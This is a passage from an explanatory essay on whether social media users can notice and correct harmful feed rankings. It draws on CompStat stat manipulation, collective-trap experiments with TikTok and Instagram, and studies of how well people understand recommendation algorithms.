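Clegg conceded that users cannot see how the algorithm works and have little idea how to change what it shows them. He thought this gave rise to half-truths about Facebook, and promised more explanations and easier controls. His dinner comparison is weakest here, since a cook's partner can see what went into the pot. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* criticises him for assuming that users can make free and informed choices. If users understand as little as Clegg says, they could overlook real harms as well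 as fear ones that don't exist.

### New York's crime figures

Software companies can change a ranking within days of finding a fault. Correction was slower with CompStat, the system of crime targets that the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. The department later claimed a fall of over 76% in the serious crimes it tracked, according to *NYPD's Compstat*. At regular meetings, senior managers reviewed the latest figures and credited or blamed the officers responsible.

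Those officers could lower the figures without preventing any crime. A theft of goods worth more than $1,000 counted as grand larceny, so recording a $1,200 laptop as worth $900 would take it out of the total. VINnews' *Retired Police Say NY Crime Stats Manipulated, Fabricated* (2010) reported that researchers also believed commanders and their aides went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

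John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and Eli Silverman sent an anonymous survey to retired officers ranked captain and above. Of the 309 who answered, 157 knew of changes to crime reports, according to City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which defends CompStat. Just over half of those who answered a further question thought the changes highly unethical, though 22.5% thought them ethical. Eterno and Silverman's *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times* (2012) dates the survey to September 2008 and the newspaper's report of it to February 2010. CompStat was about sixteen years old by then.

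Officers and some victims must have known much sooner, but each knew about only a few cases, while the public saw the total. Eterno and Silverman also used hospital records, undercover recordings and a leaked police report on one precinct, according to *The Crime Numbers Game*, a Rutgers review of their book. ABC7 New York reported that when they presented their findings to police officials, New York's police commissioner dismissed the findings as old news. Clarke is right that people eventually caught the tampering, but officials did not immediately admit that anything was wrong.

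A second survey found that more than half of respondents who had retired since 2002 knew of manipulation. But many officers may have known about the same few incidents, so the surveys cannot show how far the figures were wrong. The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that systematic manipulation seems at odds with Franklin Zimring's research on the city's long decline in crime. The manipulation and the decline could both be real. If crime really fell by 70% and officers then hid a fifth of what remained, the reported fall would be 76%.

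Some targets, such as those for inflation, last better than others. Charles Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, according to the Back of Mind newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. Inflation targets probably last better partly because a central bank does not collect the prices used to judge it, whereas New York's police recorded the crimes that counted against them. Shoppers can also see for themselves whether prices are rising.

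### Technology panics

Those who think the public is too alarmed point to a long history of similar fears. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben compares worries about smartphones and social media with earlier ones about novels and radio. In the 1940s an American paediatrician described children as addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, in terms a parent might now use about a phone.

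Orben describes a cycle in which people worry about what a new technology is doing, usually to children. Politicians take up the worry and look to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology, and their results arrive slowly. Before they have settled the question, a newer technology appears and people worry about that instead.

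The history of past panics is a good reason to distrust a fear that rests only on a technology being new, but it does not show that today's fears are mistaken. On Orben's own account, researchers often moved on before they had an answer, so many of the old fears faded without anyone refuting them. The list of panics is also selective, because people don't call a warning a panic when it proves right, as the warnings about cigarettes and leaded petrol did. Feeds also differ from radio because they adjust to each user's reactions, whereas a radio station broadcast the same programme to every child. Researchers have since found that some users overestimate how addicted they are, and that misinformation reaches fewer people than many suppose. These findings are better evidence of exaggeration than the history of radio.

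If the public overreacts to most new technologies, that weakens the claim that people notice bad proxies. An operator that gets much the same complaints about real and imagined faults cannot tell from them which proxy to change.

### More influence on others than on oneself

People also tend to think that media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets urging Black American soldiers in a unit with white officers not to risk their lives for white men. The army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers, but their officers seem to have feared they would.

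The effect could make people too alarmed about feeds. Suppose everyone in a town rates a feed's influence on their own opinions at 2 out of 10, and its influence on the average resident at 5. These ratings cannot all be right, because the influence on the average resident is the average of the influence on each of them. If the true average is 2, people worry too much about their neighbours.

But the true figure could be 5, in which case people are right about their neighbours but wrong about themselves. That would help Christiano's case, since people who think a feed hardly affects them have little reason to check. A survey of opinions about influence can't show which explanation is right. Researchers would have to change the feeds of a random group and measure how far their opinions moved compared with everyone else's. They could then compare the result with what people had predicted for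 themselves and for others.

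## The case that people know but cannot act alone

People often use an app because their friends do, and anyone who leaves alone loses touch with them. They may therefore stay even if the app makes them worse off, whereas the commercial argument in the previous section assumes they would leave. Some economists think many users already believe they would be better off without a feed, but can only remove it from their own phones while their friends keep using it. On this view, ignorance is not the main obstacle to correction.

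### An invented example of a trap

In a collective trap, each person uses a product because others do, though most would prefer that nobody used it. Suppose the students in one year of a college all have the same tastes and value a month of an app as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Situation | Value to each student |
|---|---|
| Using the app while the others use it | 2 |
| Staying off it while the others use it | −3 |
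| Nobody using it | 4 |

A student who leaves the app while the others stay goes from 2 to −3, so everyone stays. Economists usually measure the benefit of a free app by asking how much money someone would want to give it up. This student would want 5, the difference between 2 and −3, so the app appears to be worth 5 to her. Yet she is 2 worse off than if the app did not exist.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, give the two measures names:

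individual consumer surplus = value of using − value of staying off while others use = 2 − (−3) = 5

product market surplus = value of using − value when nobody uses = 2 − 4 = −2

A person is in a trap when the first is positive and the second is negative. This can happen to people who are fully informed and have perfect self-control.

Whether the students could stay off the app after leaving together depends on a fourth number, the value of using it while nobody else does. Staying off is worth 4. If using it alone is worth 1, nobody would want to go back, and the students only have to get everyone to leave. If it is worth 5, each student would be tempted to return, and an agreement to leave would need some kind of enforcement. Game theorists call this second case a prisoner's dilemma.

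In the first case, suppose the values change steadily as more students join. When a share *X* of the others use the app, using it is worth 1 + *X* and staying off is worth 4 − 7*X*. These are equal when *X* is 3/8. If a few enthusiasts bring in more than three-eighths of the year, everyone else has a reason to join. To reverse this, more than five-eighths would have to leave at about the same time.

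*How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a similar theory by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. "Instigators" join early because they gain status, and "resistors" who dislike the platform join later because staying away has become worse than joining. The economists also found that a tax equal to the harm each user does to others might not get anyone to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the app is worth 5 to a student alone on it and 2 when everyone is on it, so each student's use harms the others by 3 in total. A tax of 3 would reduce the value of using the app from 2 to −1, which is still better than the −3 a student would get by leaving alone. Nobody would leave alone until the tax exceeded 5.

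### What students would pay to switch off TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such a trap among American undergraduates in the summer of 2023. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They also surveyed 272 students about navigation apps such as Google Maps, whose non-users should be much less excluded.

They first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Software offered the student a sum, then raised or lowered it after each answer until it narrowed her price to a range of $20. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and a student picked for the study would receive the whole offer if her price was below it. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate. A student who would accept $50 but claimed to want $100 would miss out on a $70 offer.

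The researchers then asked how much money the student would want for leaving the app if they had also offered all the other participating students at her university money to leave. Finally, they asked her to suppose that she could decide for all of them, herself included. They promised to pay the others just enough to make up for losing their accounts, so that she need not worry about harming them. She first chose between switching the app off for everyone and leaving things as they were, with no money involved. The researchers then asked further questions to find out how much she would give up to get her choice.

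| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment wanted if the other students are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Value of keeping the app on for all participating students | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have given up $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone. By the standard formula, the margin of error on the $24 is about $10. The Instagram average of −$6 has a margin of about $14, so it is not clearly different from zero.

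The averages also don't show how much students disagreed. When no money was involved, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to switch the app off for everyone. Among students who did not use the app, the shares were 83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

The researchers also asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among all respondents, including non-users, 57% said yes for TikTok and 58% for Instagram, compared with 5% for Maps. But nearly half the TikTok sample did not use TikTok, and only 33% of those who did said yes. Among Instagram users, 57% did.

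Far more TikTok users wanted a month's break on campus than wanted the platform gone, which is understandable, since people can want time away from something they would miss. More Instagram users wanted the platform gone than wanted a month's break on campus, perhaps because a campus shutdown would not reach everyone a student knows. On average, students estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were at college with them.

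When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, a self-control problem that could keep people on an app even if all their friends left. About a third of each group said they would not much mind being the only one to deactivate, so the trap does not explain everyone's behaviour.

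Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. Donaldson's article still gives the TikTok figures from the 2023 draft, in which users would have to be paid $59 to quit on their own but would pay $28 to have it switched off for everyone.

### How far the results can be trusted

The mass shutdown never took place. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the recruiting company's panel included only about 7% of the undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception". Bursztyn (2025) calls the design a "hypothetical-valuation survey" in a trial registry entry also titled *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

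However, the students seem to have taken the shutdown seriously. Those in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep Instagram. But a student who helps choose for a whole campus in a survey does not have to explain the decision to her friends afterwards.

The sample probably leans towards people who like the apps less. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large minority. Most participants were women and all were aged 18 to 30, and older people may have less fear of missing out.

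Another difficulty is that nobody could give a price below zero for leaving alone, because anyone can deactivate an account for free, and this could make the first row of the table too high. As a check, the researchers assumed that every student who wanted no payment would have paid $210 to leave. The averages were still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, far above the values in the last row. The results also held when the researchers put back students who had failed attention checks or disagreed with the prices the software calculated for them.

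The Maps results show that the difference between the rows is not a clean measure of the fear of missing out. The average value of Maps stayed positive, so students will not vote to switch off just anything. But it fell by $32 between the first row and the last, compared with $53 for Instagram. The researchers suggest that students may dislike large technology companies, or dislike seeing other people on their phones. If the same attitudes lowered the social media figures by $32, then without them the average would be about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram, and the average user would want to keep both. That adjustment may be too large, because students who dislike other people's phone use may be responding to a real harm.

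The first row also depends on asking people how much they would accept to give something up. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) describes a national survey he ran after a pilot in 2018. The median Instagram user would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $100 to stop. He thinks some people gave low figures to protest against being charged, and people asked about giving up an app may not think about what else they could do with the money. So neither amount reliably measures benefit, even without a trap.

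Sunstein concludes that many young users are "entirely aware" that the platforms make them worse off. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it measured what students expected to prefer, and they could be wrong about how a month without TikTok would feel. It also covered only four weeks, and Bursztyn and colleagues leave open whether people would agree to a longer break or would gradually return. A stronger test would actually switch off an app for a whole student residence for several months and ask the residents before and after what they would pay to continue.

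Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Product market traps in social media* that the results probably apply beyond students, though with different magnitudes. They disclose that some of them founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

### Digital resignation

A student in a collective trap can leave, but would lose a lot by doing so. Other people put up with a practice because they think nothing they do will stop it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow regard this as a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage the feeling of helplessness.

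Resignation looks the same as consent in a company's records. Suppose 100 people press "accept" on a notice about tracking. Some think free access is a fair exchange for their data. Others object but assume the company will collect the data whatever they press. The company records 100 acceptances and could cite them as evidence that its users are content.

A survey can separate people who consent to a practice from people who are resigned to it by asking whether they would stop it if they could, and whether they think anything they do would stop it. Those who consent answer no to the first question, while those who are resigned answer yes to the first and no to the second. Asking whether they would leave if their friends did would pick out people in a collective trap.

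Researchers need to check the answers against behaviour, because people can easily tell an interviewer they want more control without acting on it. They could offer a random half of the respondents a simple way to refuse that demonstrably works, and tell them about any cost, such as a small fee. If most of the people classed as resigned refuse and most of those classed as consenting don't, the survey has measured a real difference. If hardly anyone refuses, many of the complaints were probably not very strong.

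### What information can and cannot change

Resigned people may be wrong about their options. Someone who believes that no setting stops the tracking can benefit at once from hearing about one that does, without anyone else's cooperation.

The students in the invented example, by contrast, already prefer a world without the app. A warning about its harms gives them no new reason to quit on their own, and each student who did so would still be 5 worse off. The operator sees every student still logged in and has no loss to investigate. It may even profit from making absence more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and X hides full threads from them, which makes it harder to stay away.

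Students might gain more from learning how many others want to leave, especially if they had underestimated how many there are. People's posts may be a poor guide to how many want to leave. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) presents a model in which some users post a more popular opinion than their own and end up worse off, though they would gain if everyone agreed to be candid.

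Arranging for people to leave together may still not be enough. About 70% of users in the experiment wanted to be paid to leave even when the researchers had also asked the other students to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues think this suggests the trap may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which people would drift back after leaving together. The evidence is not conclusive, because some students would have refused to leave and friends elsewhere would have stayed on the app. But if this interpretation is right, users would need a commitment that lasts beyond the first week, or a rule that applies to everyone.

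Researchers could test how much effect information has by itself. They could tell students in some residence halls what is known about an app's effects, and give students in other halls the same information along with a pledge to deactivate their accounts, which would take effect only if two-thirds of the hall signed. If this view is right, few students in the first group would deactivate their accounts, but many in the second would sign the pledge.

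## What people know about the systems that rank for them

Ten years ago, many Facebook users did not know that software was choosing which posts they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), interviewed 40 users from around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom opened Facebook at least once a day. They asked each user whether a friend's public post would appear in their News Feed if the friend posted one. Twenty-five of the 40 were sure it would. They thought the feed contained everything their friends posted, and when they missed something they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

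### Showing people what their feed left out

The researchers then showed participants what Facebook had left out. Their software, FeedVis, collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends and listed them beside the posts that had reached the feed. Another screen grouped friends by whether almost none, about half or nearly all of their posts had got through. This gave participants a comparison that ordinary users lack, but only with an unfiltered feed, not with a better-ranked one.

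Fifteen of the 25 were very surprised by how much longer the first column was, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Eleven found they had been wrong about their friends. Most of them had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed did not post, and one thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Another had concluded that she and a friend weren't really close, because she had never seen the friend post anything.

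Nineteen participants were annoyed or angry about the missing posts, including some who already knew about the selection. But 21 came to appreciate the selection during the session, when they saw that many of the missing posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that didn't concern them. When the researchers showed them ten posts that Facebook had included and ten it had left out, they wanted to move only 17% on average from one set to the other. They were much less happy with how Facebook treated their friends, and moved 43% of them to a different group. For instance, one participant's brother was only in the middle group.

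Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One user felt less snubbed when her posts got no response, because she now knew that many friends had never seen them. The woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook, saying she felt lied to. Twenty-one of the 30 said they had begun trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they liked.

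The researchers relied on what people told them and had no control group, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The study is better evidence of what people can get wrong than of how many do, because its sample was small and not random. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the 62.5%.

The study also suggests how users find out. Twelve of the 15 who already knew had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and seven had worked out that a feed could not hold everything. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. People who had been on Facebook for longer were not noticeably more likely to know.

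### How many people know that software selects

A larger American survey later found more awareness. In August 2020 the University of Texas asked 1,010 adults how Facebook decides which news stories might interest a user. Tameez (2021) reported that 58% correctly answered that an algorithm decides, while 22.6% thought that journalists employed by Facebook did. This second group also knew that the stories were selected, but someone who imagines an editor would expect the stories to be chosen for their importance, and might not suspect that the choice depends on what they have clicked on.

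Only 53.1% of respondents knew that an algorithm determines Google's search results, but 74.1% knew that two people could get different results for the same phrase. Some had evidently noticed that results differ without knowing that an algorithm determines them.

Knowledge varied with age and education. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 68.9% knew that an algorithm chose Facebook's stories, compared with 41.5% of those aged 60 and over. On Google, 61.6% of people with a university degree gave the right answer, compared with 46.6% of those with no more than a high-school diploma. But people over 45 were more likely than younger people to know that Facebook experiments on what users see without explicitly telling them.

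Researchers have found similar divisions elsewhere. Reporterzy.info's *Algorithmic personalization study* describes a survey of 1,213 Czechs in which awareness of personalisation differed strongly between social groups. *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"; Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) uses population surveys from 2016 and 2018 to sort internet users in Norway into six types: unaware, uncertain, affirmative, neutral, sceptical and critical. The last four types knew about algorithms but differed in their opinions of them.

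*Measuring Users' Awareness of Content Recommendation Algorithm* (Wei and Yan, 2023) surveyed 309 users of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, in a rural town in Guangxi, China. Users who had finished high school or had a bachelor's degree scored higher for awareness of the algorithm than those who had left after middle school. Awareness also varied with income, but not with age once the researchers allowed for the other differences. They recruited participants by asking people to pass the questionnaire on through messaging apps, so the sample may not represent even that town.

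These figures cannot show which country's public knows most. In *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?*, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum note that researchers differ widely in how they define and measure people's understanding of algorithms. Wei and Yan cite a Chinese study in which 67% of news-app users knew about recommendation algorithms. This figure is not comparable with the 58% in the United States because the two studies asked about different services in different ways.

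The figures are also old. People have had several more years to learn about algorithms from the news and from each other, and feeds have changed. Ofcom, the British media regulator, recently found that the share of users who thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 59% in a year (MLex, *Active social media usage decreases among UK adults, research finds*, 2026). But people can become warier of the internet without learning how a feed works.

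### Asking people to rate themselves, and testing them

Many surveys ask people how much they know without testing their knowledge. The Norwegian researchers asked respondents to rate their own awareness that algorithms present recommendations, advertisements and other content online. A single question of this kind is easy to ask, but it cannot show what people believe the algorithms do.

Brahim Zarouali and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire, the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021), and tested it for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. Respondents rate 13 statements, divided into four groups, from 1 ("not at all aware") to 5 ("completely aware"). *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness* (Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş, 2024) gives an example from each group, shortened here.

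| Group | Example of a statement |
|---|---|
| Content filtering (4 statements) | Algorithms show other people different content from what I see |
| Automated decisions (3) | Algorithms need no human judgement to decide what to show me |
| People and algorithms (3) | What algorithms recommend to me depends on my behaviour online |
| Ethics (3) | What algorithms recommend to me can reflect human prejudices |

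The scale treats every statement as true. Someone who has never thought about the matter can learn from a statement what the researchers believe and then claim to have known it already. The second example is also debatable. Software does rank posts without a person approving each one, but people choose the weights, so an engineer who knew this might hesitate to give it a 5.

Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş had 414 students rate themselves on statements translated into Turkish. The statements had an overall reliability of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1, which means that students who rated themselves highly on some statements usually did so on the others. But students who consistently exaggerated would produce the same pattern, so the figure does not show that the students' ratings were accurate.

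A test avoids this problem by asking questions with right and wrong answers. Researchers in Germany built one with 11 questions on where algorithms are used and 11 on how they work, and gave it to 1,041 internet users in October 2019. The first set included false answers, such as printed magazines, to identify people who would say yes to anything. Respondents could answer "I don't know", which reduced guessing. On average, they got 6.2 right in the first set and 5.1 in the second.

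The researchers chose the questions with a Rasch model, a standard way of working out how difficult each question is and how much each person knows:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = person's knowledge − question's difficulty

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer. A person whose knowledge equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose knowledge is 2 points higher has an 88% chance. If the model fits, researchers can replace an outdated question and still compare new scores with old ones. The researchers dropped one early question as too easy because 97% of people knew that algorithms do not use our dreams as data.

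To test whether the scores reflected practical knowledge, the researchers described a man who had bought a trekking backpack and now saw advertisements for hiking gear everywhere online. People with higher scores were more likely to know that deleting cookies would help and that restarting the computer would not. Scores rose with education and fell somewhat with age, but had almost no relation to hours spent online (a correlation of 0.09). This fits the Illinois finding that people learn little simply from using a feed, although the people there who opened Facebook most often knew more than the others.

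People may rate their knowledge higher than their test scores justify because they overestimate what they know or don't want to look ignorant. In the Douyin survey, half the users thought they knew how to switch off personalised recommendations. One of them, when interviewed, guessed that the switch was in the settings but had never looked. Experts may instead underrate themselves because they are more aware of what they don't know. Facebook's ranking reportedly used close to 100,000 factors before 2015, so an engineer might truthfully say that she did not understand why a particular post had appeared.

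Tests also have faults. In another part of the German study, people picked out pictures of things that use algorithms, and the researchers counted a television remote control as a wrong answer. People with more knowledge were slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because they were thinking of smart televisions, which recommend programmes. Guessing also inflates the results when a test has no "I don't know" option. If 40% of people know the answer to a question with three options and the rest guess, about 60% will get it right.

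### Knowing what the ranking favours

In Pew Research Center's 2018 survey *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why their feed included some posts and not others. Among users aged 18 to 29, 59% said they had a good understanding, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over.

These were self-ratings, and "why" can mean different things. A user who liked a friend's last photo and then saw another might think he understands why. He would be right that the software had used his like, but he might not know that it was predicting his reactions, or that his reply could count for far more than his like.

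In the Texas survey, 91.9% of Republicans and 83.9% of Democrats knew that Facebook makes money from advertising. Users could infer from this that Facebook gains when people stay longer. But a company funded by advertising could rank posts by clicks, viewing time or predicted survey answers, so users cannot infer from the advertising alone which proxy Facebook has chosen.

Facebook users also know little about what the company has inferred about them. Facebook kept a list of each user's supposed interests to help advertisers choose their audience, but 74% of 963 American users in a Pew survey published in 2019 did not know the list existed. For *Making sense of algorithmic profiling* (2021), Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked 292 American users to look up their own lists. Only 21% had already visited the page of interests, which was at least seven steps from the home screen, and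 13% had visited a second page showing the categories Facebook had put them in.

Some of the users were shocked at how much Facebook had inferred, but many were unimpressed. Wrong guesses surprised them only mildly, and accurate ones concerned them more. Some who had believed Facebook knew everything about them found the profile superficial. Others were not reassured, and one thought the company knew far more than the page showed. Without access to the company's records, users could not tell whether they had overestimated the profiling or had seen only part of it.

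### Folk theories

People who lack an explanation often make one up from what they see, and some of these folk theories are roughly right. Several of the Facebook users in Illinois had noticed that they saw more of a friend's posts after liking or commenting on them. A ranking that predicts reactions would have this effect, and they used the theory to manage their feeds. One user ignored certain people so that their posts would stop appearing, while others visited a friend's page to make her posts reappear.

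Other theories are wrong and can lead users to blame people unfairly. Eslami and colleagues cite research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. The feed showed baby pictures often when they were popular with other users, so a mother who posted one photo that everyone liked could seem to be posting constantly.

Some theories are hard for users to check. Some people interviewed in Britain for Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Lives 2025* (2025) suspected that their devices were listening to their conversations to choose advertisements. Büchi and colleagues think it more likely that such advertisements come from combining Facebook's data with data from other sources. Someone who suspects the microphone may switch it off, but this would not affect data from a shop or another website.

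Teenagers in an American television documentary added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook ranked commercial words higher. If such a post did well, they could not tell whether the product name had helped, because they could not see how the post would have done without it. They might therefore keep adding product names for years without finding out.

A false theory can produce evidence for itself. A user who thinks a friend has lost interest in him may stop liking her posts and visiting her page. The software then becomes less likely to show him her posts, and her apparent silence seems to confirm his theory.

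Many people also have a general idea of what algorithms are like. A large survey of Norwegian adults, which Büchi and colleagues describe, identified five such ideas: that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. An attitude the researchers called digital irritation was common across all five. Irritated users find algorithms annoying but unavoidable, though they are more active than people who are resigned to them. An operator can respond to a complaint that a feed is confining by adding variety, but can learn little about what to change from a complaint that algorithms are intangible.

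### Whether labels help

Some platforms now label posts to explain why a user is seeing them. *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025) is a study of these labels. The researchers asked 515 adult social media users in the United States for screenshots or descriptions of the labels in their feeds. Most labels referred to something the user or people in their network had done, or to someone having paid for the post. The users were critical of algorithms and wanted platforms to be more open about them.

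This shows what the labels contain and that users still want more, but not whether people who read them understand their feeds any better. The labels seem unlikely to teach people much about what a platform optimises. A label such as "Because you watched a cooking video" names one input, and may correct the belief that a friend sent the video or that a journalist chose it. It leaves out the predictions used to rank the feed, for example that this video would hold the viewer's attention for 90 seconds and a friend's news would hold it for only 20.

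Labels may also make people trust a feed more without improving their understanding of it. Wei and Yan cite research in which users were more satisfied when a platform explained its recommendations. An operator could therefore keep labels that explain very little, judging them a success because users like them.

Researchers could test whether labels help people understand how a platform ranks posts by randomly assigning users to four groups. One group would see ordinary labels, another would see labels that also state what the ranking predicts, a third would see no labels, and a fourth would use a tool like FeedVis to compare feeds. After a month, all four groups would see pairs of new posts and say which one the platform would rank higher for them. Including the fourth group would test whether people learn more from comparing feeds than from reading explanations.

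### Knowing what the system does to them

Questions about effects usually ask for an opinion, which nobody can mark right or wrong. The Douyin questionnaire, for example, included the statement that personalised recommendations can worsen social inequality and bias. The researchers counted agreement as awareness, but someone might disagree after thinking carefully about the evidence. The statement is also about society, so a user may agree with it and have no idea whether her own feed has changed her views.

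FeedVis came closer to measuring knowledge of effects, because it used a record of friends' posts to show when a participant wrongly believed that a friend had not been posting. No such record exists for a feed's effects on mood, sleep or political opinions. Researchers can ask people whether social media has made them less happy, but cannot tell from the answers alone whether those people are right.

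### Knowing what could be done

There is better survey data on whether users think they can control their feeds and whether they try to. In Pew's 2018 survey, 14% of Facebook users thought ordinary users had a lot of control over their feed and 28% thought they had none. Only about a third had tried to influence what they saw. The share who had tried fell with age, from 46% of users under 50 to 28% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those aged 65 and over.

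Among people who thought users had a lot of control over their feeds, half had tried to influence their own, compared with 24% of those who thought users had none. Believing that users have control may encourage people to try the settings. But people who have tried them and seen something change are also more likely to believe in control, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

China requires platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. When Wei and Yan surveyed Douyin users, the switch was at least four steps deep, and some said it was too much trouble to reach. After the questionnaire showed the steps to anyone who did not know them, a third of users chose to switch off personalised videos and two-thirds personalised advertisements. People more aware of the privacy and ethical problems were more likely to give up personalised videos, while those more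 aware of the personalisation itself were more likely to keep them. Learning how a feed works may therefore make some people value it more, though this leaves open whether it leads others to put pressure on operators.

### A survey of the missing knowledge

Researchers have measured whether people know that a system selects what they see much more often than whether people know what the ranking favours. None of the four groups of statements in the awareness scale covers what a ranking favours, and the German test was designed to cover algorithms in general. Researchers have least often measured whether people know what effects their own feed has, since the researchers first need to know those effects themselves.

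Researchers could fairly easily test whether users know what a ranking favours if the platform has published its weights. On one reading of the code that X released in 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A survey could ask users which counts more and roughly by how much. It could also ask how sure they are, because people who are confident and wrong would be the most likely to press for a change that does not help. To give respondents a reason to admit ignorance, the survey could pay a small sum for right answers and pay more for "I don't know" than for a wrong guess.

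To test whether people know how ranking affects them, researchers would have to combine the survey with an experiment. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent there fell by 20%. Researchers could have asked users who kept the ordinary feed how much less time they would spend if their posts appeared in date order. If their average guess had been 5%, users would have been underestimating the ranking's effect on their time. The same method would work for sleep or knowledge of the news if researchers measured those in both groups. Researchers could then tell whether people are right on average, but not which individuals are right about themselves.

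To test whether people know how to use the remedies, interviewers could ask them to switch off personalised recommendations on their own phones, and time them. If researchers gave the same questions and tasks to random samples in several countries every year, they could also tell whether the differences between countries are real and whether people's knowledge is catching up with the systems as they change.

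## Whether users can tell if a feed is good for them

Many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), lists social media and smartphones among the activities for which people most often report a self-control problem. But the same people keep opening the apps, and operators count each visit as a sign that they want more. Their complaints and their behaviour can't both be a good guide to what benefits them, so researchers need independent evidence to find out which to believe.

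The answer also depends on what the feed is compared with. A feed can be better for someone than no app but worse than the same posts in a different order. A user who says Instagram is good for her may be right that she would miss it, but not know whether another ranking would suit her better.

### When impulse keeps people watching

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who do things they would rather not do. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

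The model divides a user into an impulsive side, which reacts only to the post it has just seen, and a considered side, which thinks ahead. After each post, the impulsive side makes the user continue to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stop. Each post is worth *v* on average to the considered side until it loses interest, and nothing after that. It stays interested after each post with probability *q*. Viewing a post also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

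A visit therefore has two phases. The user first views 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After she has had enough, she views another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average out of impulse and loses *W* on each.

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

average posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the considered side keeps her away, so both figures are zero. The table gives invented cases in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, with rounded results.

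| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who sees visits lengthen from 10 posts to 14 cannot tell whether the user is gaining more from the feed or less. In the model, if the operator keeps making the feed more tempting, viewing rises to 20 posts, at which point the user gets no benefit, and then drops abruptly to zero. This weakens the commercial argument that operators will notice when they annoy people, because the user leaves only after a long period of rising viewing figures.

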